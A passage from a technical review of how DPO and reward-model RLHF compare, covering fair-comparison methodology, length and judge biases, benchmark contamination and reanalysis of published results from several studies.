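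| Few pairs and a simple true reward | RLHF is better if the labels favour correct answers | RLHF is better if the labels favour true statements | No clear prediction |

Missing answers come closest to producing a trade between variety and reliability. If DPO shifts probability to many answers that nobody has judged, its output could become both more varied and less reliable. DPO's failure on competitive programming, where almost every possible program is wrong, would be consistent with this. But the probability doesn't have to spread out. In the three-answer example, the policy goes from an even split between two answers to giving one answer 90% of the time, which reduces variety with no gain in quality. Displacement is ambiguous in the same way, since the 0.29 in the worked example could go to a thousand different answers or to one. Both methods also tend to concentrate probability on fewer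 answers, which works against any gain in variety.

Limits on the networks and the data affect how well each method learns the preferences in the labels. If the labels rank fluent answers above true ones, the method that learns better will produce more answers that are fluent but false. Either method could be the better learner, depending on the networks. No mechanism described here predicts that DPO models will be more fluent or varied in exchange for being less accurate and making more false statements.

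## Setting up a fair comparison

Published comparisons of DPO with reward-model RLHF often differ in more than the method. One method may start from a better model, learn from cleaner preference pairs or get more tuning, and any of these can change which one performs better.

### The same starting model and pairs

Both methods should start from the same SFT model and use the same labelled pairs. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran DPO on a set of pairs, trained a reward model on the same pairs, and ran PPO with that reward model on the prompts from those pairs. A larger reward model or extra prompts might have improved PPO, but it would then be harder to tell how much of the difference from DPO came from the method itself.

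DPO seems more sensitive than PPO to a mismatch between the starting model and the preference pairs. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* tested this on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels helpfulness and safety separately. The experiment used Llama 2 7B, so its scores are only of historical interest, but few later studies vary the data as systematically.

The researchers first trained the model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. In each preference pair, they preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. In some runs they added a second round of SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers. They scored the results with models that played no part in training. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a model released by the SafeRLHF team.

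| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | -2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | -4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | -1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both answers are safe | 95.8% | -2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7% | -3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | -2.96 |
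| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after SFT on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The extra SFT raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points but barely raised PPO's, which was already close to 100%. DPO's safety rate ranged from 55% to nearly 100% with the same base model and loss.

Filtering the pairs can even reverse the methods' ranking. When training used only pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, PPO's safety rate was 94.9% and its helpfulness fell to -8.04, while DPO did better on both measures. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned only about safety, which led PPO to produce frequent refusals. The comparison isn't exactly matched, since the PPO runs seem to have started from the Alpaca model and the DPO runs from the safer one.

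The paper's main SafeRLHF results have a similar problem. They compare DPO trained with filtered pairs and extra SFT (95.8%) to PPO trained with neither (99.5%). When both methods start from the same model and use all the pairs, the gap is much larger, with DPO at 71.8% and PPO at 99.6%.

### Fresh answers and iterative DPO

The iterative runs started from a model that had been through SFT on safe answers. This model generated new answers, a learned reward model labelled them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. For the next round, the latest model generated the answers and served as the reference model.

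Iterative DPO uses a reward model and the policy's own answers, so it differs from PPO mainly in the loss and in how often the trainer generates new answers. If PPO beats plain DPO but not iterative DPO, the likely cause is the source of the training answers rather than the DPO loss. On SafeRLHF, fresh answers closed the gap between DPO and PPO in safety but not in helpfulness.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied only how often they generated new training answers. They started every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, used ordinary chat prompts, and scored the answers with one existing reward model. DPO trained on the best and worst answer to each prompt, while GRPO used the scores of all the answers. Offline DPO used only answers from the starting model.

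| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge | Arena-Hard, older GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.3 | 27.8 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 38.3 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, new answers every 10 updates | 59.4 | 43.0 | 61.1 |
| DPO, new answers every update | 60.1 | 50.4 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 55.0 | 54.3 | 59.1 |

Refreshing the answers as the policy changed raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by over 20 points, far more than the difference between online DPO and GRPO. Offline DPO already used pairs generated by its own starting model and labelled by the same reward model, so matching the data at the start was not enough. Lanchantin and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, where rewards came from checking the answers.

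The ranking on Arena-Hard also depends on the judge. GPT-4o ranked GRPO above online DPO, while the older GPT-4 model ranked them the other way round. In both cases the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

### Getting PPO to work

PPO has more settings than DPO, and poor settings can make the model worse. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* measured this effect with a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on APPS, a set of programming problems. The scores are the percentage of introductory problems that the model solved within five attempts.

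| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% |
| PPO with a batch of 64 answers | 18.0% |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% |
| With a larger batch as well | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4% |

An output's advantage is how much better or worse it scored than the value model predicted. **Advantage normalisation** subtracts the batch's average advantage from each output's advantage, then divides by the batch's standard deviation. In this experiment, a program earned 10 points if it passed every test and none otherwise. Without normalisation, the size of each update depends on that arbitrary 10 and on how many programs passed.

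PPO estimates the direction of improvement from a sample of answers, so **larger batches** make the estimate less noisy. This matters most when success is rare. If 2% of programs pass, about 27% of batches of 64 contain no passing programs, while a batch of 512 (the paper's default) contains about ten on average.

With a moving reference model, the trainer shifts the reference model's weights slightly towards the policy's after each update, using an exponential moving average. The KL penalty then mainly limits how fast the policy changes, and holds it less tightly to the SFT model. This helps if the best policy is far from the SFT model, but it also changes the objective, so a comparison with DPO is unfair if DPO's reference model is frozen.

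These changes determine which method does better, since iterative DPO solved 34.2% of the same problems, more than untuned PPO but fewer than tuned PPO. On HH-RLHF dialogue, the changes made little difference, raising PPO's reward score only from 0.706 to 0.718, compared with 0.611 for DPO.

The same settings do not suit every project. Ivison and colleagues got good results on general chat with batches of 64. Generating 512 answers at a time, while still updating the policy on 64, cut their training time from 60 hours to 12 but lowered the average benchmark score from 61.7 to 61.1. The later updates on each set of 512 used answers from a slightly outdated policy. A simple warning sign of bad tuning is a PPO model that scores below the SFT model it started from.

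### Matching distance instead of beta

Using the same beta for both methods may not make the comparison fair. Beta has the same meaning in their shared objective, but in training the same value can move the two policies very different distances from the reference model, because only PPO applies the penalty to the policy's current answers.

Even within DPO, beta is a poor guide to distance. Let $\Delta$ be how much the log probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers has grown since the start of training. The DPO loss for the pair is $\log(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, and the strength of its push on the gap is

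$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

At the start $\Delta$ is zero, so the push is $\beta/2$. Reducing beta loosens the constraint in theory, but it also makes the first updates smaller. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models training as stopping once the push falls below some tolerance $\tau$. The gap then ends at

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

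provided that beta is above $2\tau$. Below that, training never gets going. With $\tau$ at 0.0006, roughly the value that fitted the experiments, a beta of 0.001 gives no movement, 0.002 gives a gap of about 424, and 0.01 gives about 275.

The experiments showed the same pattern. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with five random seeds per setting and a fixed learning rate. The final KL divergence was 0.83 per token with beta at 0.002 and 0.54 with beta at 0.01, while at much smaller values of beta the model barely changed. These runs used plain gradient descent. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, adjusts its own step sizes, which hides much of the effect, although the effect returned when beta was very small.

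The training loss doesn't measure the distance either. A gap of 10 with beta at 0.1 and a gap of 100 with beta at 0.01 both give a loss of 0.313, although the second policy has moved much further.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives a small example of how comparing methods at the same beta can be misleading. It tested offline DPO and online GRPO at the same four beta values on a narrow audio task. At low beta, DPO failed to follow the required output format. GRPO followed it because its reward penalised every badly formatted answer, so comparing the two at a single low beta would mostly have measured formatting.

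A better procedure is to train each method with several betas, sample each resulting model's answers to the same prompts, and measure the KL divergence on those answers. Plotting quality against divergence then shows which method gains more quality at the same divergence. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, did this for DPO and seven related losses on Llama 3.1 8B. Some losses scored higher, but their confidence intervals overlapped with the others'.

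Someone choosing between the methods also needs to know the best score each can reach at any distance from the reference model, because a method that moves the model further than necessary can still produce the better model.

### Controlling for answer length

Longer answers tend to win when a language model is the judge, but they also contain more statements that could be wrong. A method that produces longer answers could therefore look better at chat and worse at factuality purely because of length.

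DPO can lengthen answers far beyond anything in its data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers in those datasets were only about 5% and 8% longer than the rejected ones, but the DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average. Lower betas gave longer answers.

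Their remedy subtracts a cost of $\alpha$ per token from the reward. Working through the DPO derivation again with this cost adds one term to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. When the chosen answer is longer, the extra term already accounts for part of the preference, so the pair has less influence on the policy than it would without the term, and it has more when the chosen answer is shorter.

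With the length term, models trained at a beta of 0.05 wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models trained at 0.5, so the two could be compared at equal length. The models with the length term had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries, with GPT-4 as judge. They had also moved further from the reference model. Park and colleagues found only a weak link between length and KL divergence overall, so matching models on one doesn't ensure that they match on the other.

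Reward-model RLHF can also favour long answers, because reward models often score them more highly. In the chat experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, answers generally grew longer during online training. To account for this, they chose the version of each model with the best length-adjusted reward and used AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled score. These adjustments are only approximate, so the average answer length for each method is still worth reporting.

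### Equal tuning effort

Tuning one method carefully and running the other with default settings favours the first. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six betas and four learning rates for every loss, most of the advantages over DPO that earlier papers had claimed disappeared. The original version of one loss, ASFT, has no beta. Adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43.4 points, to 87.2%, compared with 91.2% for DPO.

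Tuning was less even in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. For DPO, the researchers fixed the learning rate and tried several batch sizes. They trained DPO for two epochs (passes through the data) on the dialogue datasets, but trained PPO for five and kept the version that did best on validation data. They also tested different betas on HH-RLHF, where DPO scored between 0.597 and 0.611 and PPO between 0.629 and 0.720. A bad beta therefore does not explain DPO's loss there, though a bad learning rate still could.

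Ivison and colleagues searched over settings for both methods, including three betas and three learning rates for DPO and four KL penalties for PPO. PPO led by an average of 0.7 points across five datasets. The tasks also differed, so more even tuning accounts for at most part of the smaller gap.

Equal effort can also mean the same number of runs or the same computing time. On UltraFeedback, Ivison and colleagues took about three days to train with PPO and nine hours with DPO, so the same computing time would allow several times as many DPO runs as PPO runs. Researchers should report whether they held runs or computing time equal.

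The benchmark used for tuning also matters. As Ivison and colleagues lowered PPO's KL penalty, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving but its score on GSM8K mathematics fell. The best penalty also depended on the reward model, and training with the larger one worked with a lower penalty. In a three-epoch run, accuracy on instructions with precise constraints peaked halfway through the first epoch and GSM8K accuracy peaked at the end of that epoch, while the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising. Choosing the settings and stopping point by a chat score alone can therefore create an apparent trade-off between chat quality and accuracy.

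### Random seeds and many variants

Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives different scores. In Li (2026), *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, five runs of plain DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 49.8% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A two-point lead based on single runs could easily be due to chance. It is also worth checking that a new seed changes the run, because Li found a software fault that had made some runs identical.

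Error bars often leave out the variation between training runs. Lanchantin and colleagues calculate theirs for mathematics by sampling 50 answers per problem from one trained model. These error bars show how precisely they measured that model, but not how much a second training run would differ.

Small test sets add more noise. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* used GPT-4 to compare PPO and DPO on 100 dialogue prompts, and PPO won 42, lost 30 and tied 28. If the methods were equally good, the 72 comparisons that weren't ties would still split at least this unevenly about one time in five.

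Testing many variants also raises the chance of a false positive. Li compared 19 variants with plain DPO. If none differed from it and the tests were independent, there would be a 62% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0026.

Two variants beat DPO by about four points, with p-values of 0.013 and 0.019, which meet the usual significance threshold but not the corrected one. The only variant whose difference from DPO met the corrected threshold was 11.5 points worse. The others could still be better than DPO, because five runs each are too few to confirm a four-point gain at such a strict threshold. Li also used default settings for each variant, so tuning might have changed the ranking.

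### A checklist for published comparisons

- **Starting point:** Did both methods start from the same SFT model and use the same labelled pairs, with the same filtering?
- **Type of DPO:** Did DPO train once on fixed pairs, or repeatedly on fresh answers? Who or what labelled them?
- **Type of reward:** Did the reinforcement learning use a reward model trained on preferences, or a check with access to correct answers?
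- **PPO's health:** Did PPO at least improve on its own SFT model?
- **Distance:** How far did each policy move from the reference model, measured on its own answers?
- **Length:** How long were the answers, and does the result hold at similar lengths?
- **Tuning:** How many settings did the researchers try for each method, and which score did they use to choose the final model?
- **Noise:** Do the error bars cover repeated training runs, or only repeated sampling from one model?
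- **Selection:** How many methods, benchmarks and judges did the researchers try, and does the winner survive a correction or a change of judge?

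## Studies that score several qualities on the same models

Researchers can detect a trade-off between two qualities only by measuring both on the same models. Few comparisons of DPO with reward-model RLHF cover accuracy, false statements and variety together, but one study from 2024 and one from 2026 come close.

### Six abilities and five sets of preferences

For their main comparison, Ivison and colleagues took Tülu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model that had already been through SFT, and trained it with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets. Both methods used the same labelled pairs. StackExchange pairs come from votes on question-and-answer sites, Chatbot Arena pairs from volunteers who chat with two models at once, and HH-RLHF pairs from paid annotators. In Nectar and UltraFeedback, language models wrote and ranked the answers. The researchers cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs,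 while Chatbot Arena had 20,465.

They grouped 11 benchmarks into six abilities. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's, recomputed from the paper's results, so a positive number means PPO did better.

| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | TruthfulQA | Safety | MMLU | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | -2.0 | +0.6 | -0.2 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | -1.0 | +0.5 | -2.7 | +12.1 | -0.2 | -1.1 |
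| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | -2.0 | -0.6 | -0.3 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | -8.0 | -0.7 | -0.4 | -1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | -0.1 | +0.7 | +1.6 |
| **Average of all five** | +1.3 | +2.9 | -2.5 | +2.3 | -0.1 | +0.1 |
| Average without Nectar | +0.3 | +2.0 | -1.1 | +3.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Average without Chatbot Arena | +1.9 | +3.5 | -2.5 | -0.2 | -0.1 | +0.4 |

On average, PPO scores better on reasoning, coding and safety, and DPO scores better on truthfulness, but much of this pattern comes from two datasets. The five reasoning differences add up to 6.5 points, of which 5.4 come from Nectar. The other four average 0.3. Nectar also accounts for 8.0 of the 12.5 points that PPO loses on TruthfulQA.

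PPO's safety advantage over DPO comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model less safe. The SFT model scored 91.8 on safety, and training on this dataset lowered the score to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the Chatbot Arena volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. If so, PPO scored higher on safety because it learned that preference less thoroughly. On the other five abilities, PPO scored an average of 0.9 points lower than DPO after training on this dataset.

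Coding is the only ability on which PPO beat DPO with all five datasets. Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's overall lead of 0.7 points is statistically significant, and a paired t-test on the five overall differences gives a p-value of about 0.04. The same test on individual abilities gives about 0.05 for coding, 0.20 for TruthfulQA, 0.30 for reasoning and 0.41 for safety. Five datasets with one run per method are too few to establish most of these differences.

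PPO's lead also varied across the three instruction-following tests. It led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat answers, and tended to do better on the original AlpacaEval. Yet its lead across the category was only 0.1 points. The third test, IFEval, checks precise constraints such as a minimum number of words. If the category score is a plain average of the three tests, PPO must have been at least three points behind on IFEval. So PPO may have improved the answers by the judge's standards while making the model worse at doing exactly what the user asked.

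### What MMLU and TruthfulQA can show

The paper uses MMLU for "factuality" and TruthfulQA for "truthfulness", but neither is a general test for hallucination.

MMLU tests whether a model can pick the right answer to multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, which depends mostly on what the model learned in pretraining. The model writes no text of its own, so it cannot invent anything. Preference training also barely changes the score. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, and all 14 models scored between 54.7 and 55.7, against 55.4 for the SFT model. A difference of 0.1 between PPO and DPO is therefore almost no evidence of how often either model makes false statements.

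The models in this study wrote free-text answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions, and two classifiers judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The score is the percentage of answers that were both, so a model can't do well by declining to comment. A high score shows that a model avoids well-known myths, but the model could still make up dates in a biography. One model can also score much higher than another without knowing more. Llama 2 Chat 13B scored 88.0 and the Tülu SFT model scored 56.6, although Llama 2 Chat was about two points lower on MMLU, which tests knowledge.

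The result on Nectar also has a problem, because Nectar contains TruthfulQA questions. Users pointed this out in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. The staff of a model leaderboard then tested several suspect models and found signs of training on the benchmark. UltraFeedback originally had the same problem, which the forum user natolambert had reported earlier in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. Ivison and colleagues used a version of UltraFeedback without those questions, but they don't mention removing them from Nectar.

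This could favour DPO, which trains the policy directly on the labelled answers to those questions, while in PPO the labels affect the policy only through the reward model. The results fit this explanation, since DPO's biggest lead on TruthfulQA came with Nectar, and PPO was ahead with the cleaned UltraFeedback. But when Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 811 pairs that used only TruthfulQA questions, the score fell slightly, from 56.6 to 55.7. The training set was too small for this to rule out the explanation, but the result shows that training on the questions isn't enough to raise the score.

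Even without contamination, the TruthfulQA differences are unstable. DPO scored 67.4 when trained on the full 500,000 StackExchange pairs, but 56.2 when trained on 60,908 of them. That 11-point gap is larger than any TruthfulQA difference between the methods. The ranking also changed with the base model. On UltraFeedback, PPO was 2.2 points ahead of DPO with the Llama 2 model but 1.8 points behind with Llama 3 8B. PPO still had the higher overall average on Llama 3, 64.9 against 64.1, although one sentence in the paper says that DPO did better.

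These results support only one part of the claimed trade, that DPO loses accuracy. The evidence for that is good for code and weak for reasoning. DPO mostly scored higher than PPO on TruthfulQA, although the claim predicts that it would produce more falsehoods. DPO also scored lower with the chat judge, so it didn't gain the better-sounding text that was supposed to make up for the lost accuracy.

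Ivison and colleagues did not measure variety directly, but their coding score offers some indirect evidence. It counts a problem as solved if any of ten sampled programs passes the tests, which favours models that try different approaches. If DPO had made the programs more usefully varied, it should have narrowed the gap with PPO on this score. With UltraFeedback, the dataset that produced the best models under both methods, there was almost no trade-off between abilities, as PPO led on five and was 0.1 behind on the sixth.

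### Factuality, diversity and conciseness

Janiak and colleagues published the final version of their study in March 2026 at a student workshop of a computational linguistics conference. The study comes closer to testing the whole claim because it includes scores for diversity and for factuality in free text.

The researchers started from LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, after SFT on general instructions, and trained it with DPO, PPO and two related methods, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from answers individually marked as good or bad. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and uses no reference model. All four methods used the same mixture of general preference pairs and safety pairs, including for training PPO's reward model.

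A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged each answer against a reference answer, one quality at a time. A factuality score of 0.7 means the judge rated 70% of the answers at least as factual as the reference. To measure diversity, Janiak and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and compared their wording and meaning.

The scores below are for a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, so higher values give more varied answers. The AlpacaFarm test prompts resemble the training prompts. AlpacaEval has less familiar prompts, and Sequential Instructions has harder ones.

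| Test prompts | Quality | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (familiar) | Factuality | 0.740 | 0.765 | 0.776 |
| | Diversity | 0.469 | 0.474 | 0.480 |
| | Conciseness | 0.612 | 0.431 | 0.621 |
| AlpacaEval | Factuality | 0.605 | 0.662 | 0.589 |
| | Diversity | 0.536 | 0.522 | 0.536 |
| | Conciseness | 0.487 | 0.256 | 0.561 |
| Sequential Instructions | Factuality | 0.758 | 0.850 | 0.754 |
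| | Diversity | 0.498 | 0.490 | 0.498 |
| | Conciseness | 0.580 | 0.296 | 0.550 |

On familiar prompts, DPO and reward-model RLHF were about equally factual: the gap of 0.011 is smaller than the standard error of about 0.019 expected from 1,033 prompts. On AlpacaEval, DPO led by 0.073, roughly three standard errors, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the lead. On Sequential Instructions, DPO led by 0.096.

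DPO's answers were less varied than PPO's on all three sets, but the differences were tiny and the two parts of the diversity score gave opposite results. On AlpacaEval, DPO scored higher for variety in wording (0.782 against 0.769) and PPO scored higher for variety in meaning (0.302 against 0.261). The measure of meaning uses Sentence-BERT, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) notes that such models usually learn from human writing, and that nobody had properly checked whether they capture real differences in content between AI-written answers.

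The researchers also tested summaries of Reddit posts, using a separate classifier to detect unsupported claims. DPO and PPO scored about the same, at 0.812 and 0.805. The published diversity scores for these summaries, 0.394 for DPO and 0.416 for PPO, seem to be inverted. They equal one minus the average of the wording and meaning scores, while every other diversity score equals the average itself. The corrected scores are 0.606 for DPO and 0.584 for PPO, which makes DPO's summaries slightly more varied.

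Taken at face value, these results go against the claimed trade-off. DPO was more factual than PPO on unfamiliar prompts, and the two showed no clear difference in variety. Models trained with either method answered far fewer harmful requests than the SFT model did and rarely refused harmless ones. The judge also rated grammar and spelling, the study's closest measure of fluency, but the paper doesn't report those scores for PPO.

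### Longer answers may explain DPO's lead

The methods differ most in length. On AlpacaEval, the judge rated 56% of PPO's answers at least as concise as the reference, but only 26% of DPO's. Janiak and colleagues define factuality as both accuracy and completeness, so a longer answer could score higher by being more complete without being more accurate.

The other methods in the study fit this explanation. The table also includes best-of-16 sampling, in which PPO's reward model picks the best of 16 answers from the SFT model.

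| Method, on AlpacaEval | Conciseness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.561 | 0.589 |
| SFT | 0.487 | 0.605 |
| ORPO | 0.441 | 0.621 |
| Best of 16 | 0.335 | 0.626 |
| KTO | 0.319 | 0.669 |
| DPO | 0.256 | 0.662 |

Except in the last two rows, factuality rises each time conciseness falls. The pattern is similar on Sequential Instructions and much weaker on the familiar prompts. Six methods on one test set aren't enough to prove that length causes the higher scores. But without a comparison at equal length, we can't tell whether DPO made fewer errors or covered more of each question.

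The instructions to the judge may have made this worse. They include a worked example about whether the word "dish" is related to "grass". The reference answer is that the words aren't directly related. The other answer is longer and gives a false origin for "dish", an old Slavic word for grass, yet the example rates it as better on factuality. The example seems to be a translation from Polish, where it may have made more sense.

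The judge's agreement with people doesn't remove this concern. Human annotators agreed with it on factuality 77.6% of the time, but they rated answers from four much stronger models, not the study's 7B models. They also had only two options, at least as good as the reference or worse. If the annotators and the judge had each randomly chosen the first option for three-quarters of the answers, they would have agreed 62.5% of the time. AI judges often disagreed with each other too. On answers sampled at temperature 1.0, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the Llama judge on factuality only 61 to 63% of the time. Random errors by the judge would mostly make a real difference between DPO and PPO harder to detect, but a preference for longer answers could make a difference appear where none exists.

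### Two versions of the PPO results

The paper's appendix contains two conflicting sets of PPO results at a temperature of 0.1. One table lists PPO's scores, and another lists error rates for every method. Subtracting the error rates from 1 should give the same scores, but for PPO it doesn't.

| Test prompts, temperature 0.1 | Quality | DPO | PPO, from the table of scores | PPO, from the table of error rates |
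|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (familiar) | Factuality | 0.779 | 0.762 | 0.768 |
| | Conciseness | 0.490 | 0.642 | 0.306 |
| AlpacaEval | Factuality | 0.634 | 0.589 | 0.657 |
| | Conciseness | 0.317 | 0.584 | 0.171 |
| Sequential Instructions | Factuality | 0.827 | 0.745 | 0.842 |
| | Conciseness | 0.311 | 0.587 | 0.180 |

On AlpacaEval and Sequential Instructions, DPO is more factual than PPO in the first table but less factual in the second. The two tables also give different diversity scores. The 2025 preprint by Janiak and colleagues has the same conflict, so it didn't arise during publication.

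The table of scores is probably the right one. It matches the figures in the main text and the paper's conclusion that PPO is fairly concise. The two tables also agree at temperature 1.0, where PPO's conciseness on AlpacaEval is 0.561. For the other version to be right, lowering the temperature would have to cut that score to 0.171, but it made DPO's answers slightly more concise. The conflicting rows may come from a different PPO model. Janiak and colleagues mention an earlier one, from the project that created their training data, that tended to write long answers. PPO's false-refusal rates at temperature 0.1 may have the same problem, because the paper's safety scores can't be reproduced from them.

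The results at temperature 1.0 therefore still hold, but the low-temperature comparison is unreliable until someone corrects it. If the stray rows do describe another PPO model, that model wrote longer answers than DPO and the judge rated it more factual on two of the three test sets, as one would expect if length raises the score.

### How far the PPO model moved

The PPO model in this study also seems to have changed very little on ordinary prompts, since its factuality and diversity on AlpacaEval and Sequential Instructions are almost the same as the SFT model's. Janiak and colleagues chose a strong KL penalty (a beta of 0.4, against 0.1 for DPO) to keep the KL divergence below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that. They don't report how far the DPO model moved from the SFT model, so part of the gap between the DPO and PPO models may come from how far each one moved rather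 than from the training method.

Best-of-16 sampling made the SFT model's answers longer and slightly raised their factuality score, while PPO, with the same reward model, made them shorter and slightly lowered it. This suggests that PPO did not make full use of the reward model. A PPO run with a weaker penalty might have behaved more like DPO, but with more needless refusals.

It is also a single PPO run, and PPO runs can differ a lot. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with three random seeds per method. For each seed, the researchers trained one model to be more helpful and another to be less helpful, then took the difference between the two models' weights. The average cosine similarity between the differences from two seeds was 0.999 for DPO and 0.257 for PPO, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Models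 with different weights can still behave alike, so this doesn't show how much PPO's factuality score would vary, but it is a good reason to want more than one run.

Janiak and colleagues repeated part of the study on a newer model, Qwen2, and report that the trade-offs were consistent across the two models. But they didn't run PPO on Qwen2, so those results don't compare DPO with reward-model RLHF. Their only evidence for that comparison is one pair of runs on an old 7B model, which doesn't support the claimed trade-off and is too weak to establish the reverse.

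### Other studies with several scores

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained the same SFT models with DPO and with PPO on the HH-RLHF dataset. The four base models had 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They scored the models on truthfulness, ethics, toxicity, bias and privacy, and the two methods mostly changed the scores in the same direction. For example, the share of immoral actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and to 40.3% with DPO.

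Li and colleagues found that truthfulness fell by an average of 25% across all models and both methods, mostly during SFT, before the methods diverged. They used TruthfulQA and asked the models to choose from a list of answers. Ivison and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, but let the models write their own answers and mostly saw scores rise after preference training. The format may not be the whole reason for the different results, since the models and data differ as well, but reported rises and falls in TruthfulQA scores can come from quite different tests.

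A more recent study, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), covers quality and variety but not factuality. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on Reddit posts and on news articles, which it had not trained on. GPT-5-nano judged each summary against a human-written one. The researchers also scored how much 16 summaries of the same text differed in meaning.

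| Method | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| PPO with a reward model | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| GRPO with a reward model | 62.6% | 58.8% |

On Reddit posts, PPO scored below the SFT model it started from, which suggests a badly tuned run. Karouzos and colleagues partly blame PPO's instability. The GRPO run is the better example of reward-model RLHF here. On the kind of text used in training, DPO's summaries scored much higher with the judge than GRPO's, but GRPO's were more varied. The diversity score was 0.46 after SFT, 0.35 after GRPO and 0.24 after DPO. On news articles, DPO lost its advantage in quality, and GRPO's summaries were slightly better.

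DPO gained quality, as measured by the judge's preferences, but lost variety, which is the opposite of the trade-off in the claim. Win rates don't measure whether a summary contains false statements, so it's unclear from this study whether the DPO summaries the judge preferred were more accurate or only more appealing.

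## Testing mathematics and code

A program can check answers to mathematics and programming tasks, so a judge's preference for long or polished text doesn't affect the score. However, many comparisons on these tasks are between DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which doesn't use a learned reward model.

### How the scoring works

In mathematics tests, a program usually extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a reference answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this simple but brittle, because a model may solve the problem but write the answer in a form the program doesn't recognise. Better checkers accept equivalent forms, such as 2/4 and 0.5.

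Better formatting can therefore look like better reasoning. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems but gives its answer in the format the checker accepts only 80% of the time, so it scores 48%. Training that fixes only the format raises the score to 60%, although the model is no better at mathematics.

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites earlier work in which Qwen models' scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose even when the training reward was random or depended only on format. One possible cause is that the models saw the test problems in pretraining. For the 2026 paper, the researchers used a Llama model instead. A comparison that relies on Qwen and MATH alone deserves some suspicion.

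Unit tests catch most wrong programs, but a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested input.

Code benchmarks often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Suppose a test has two problems. Model A solves each half the time, while model B always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but model A's pass@5 is $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97%, while model B's is still 50%. A method can therefore improve pass@1 by making a model more consistent without enabling it to solve any new problems.

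### DPO and PPO on competitive programming

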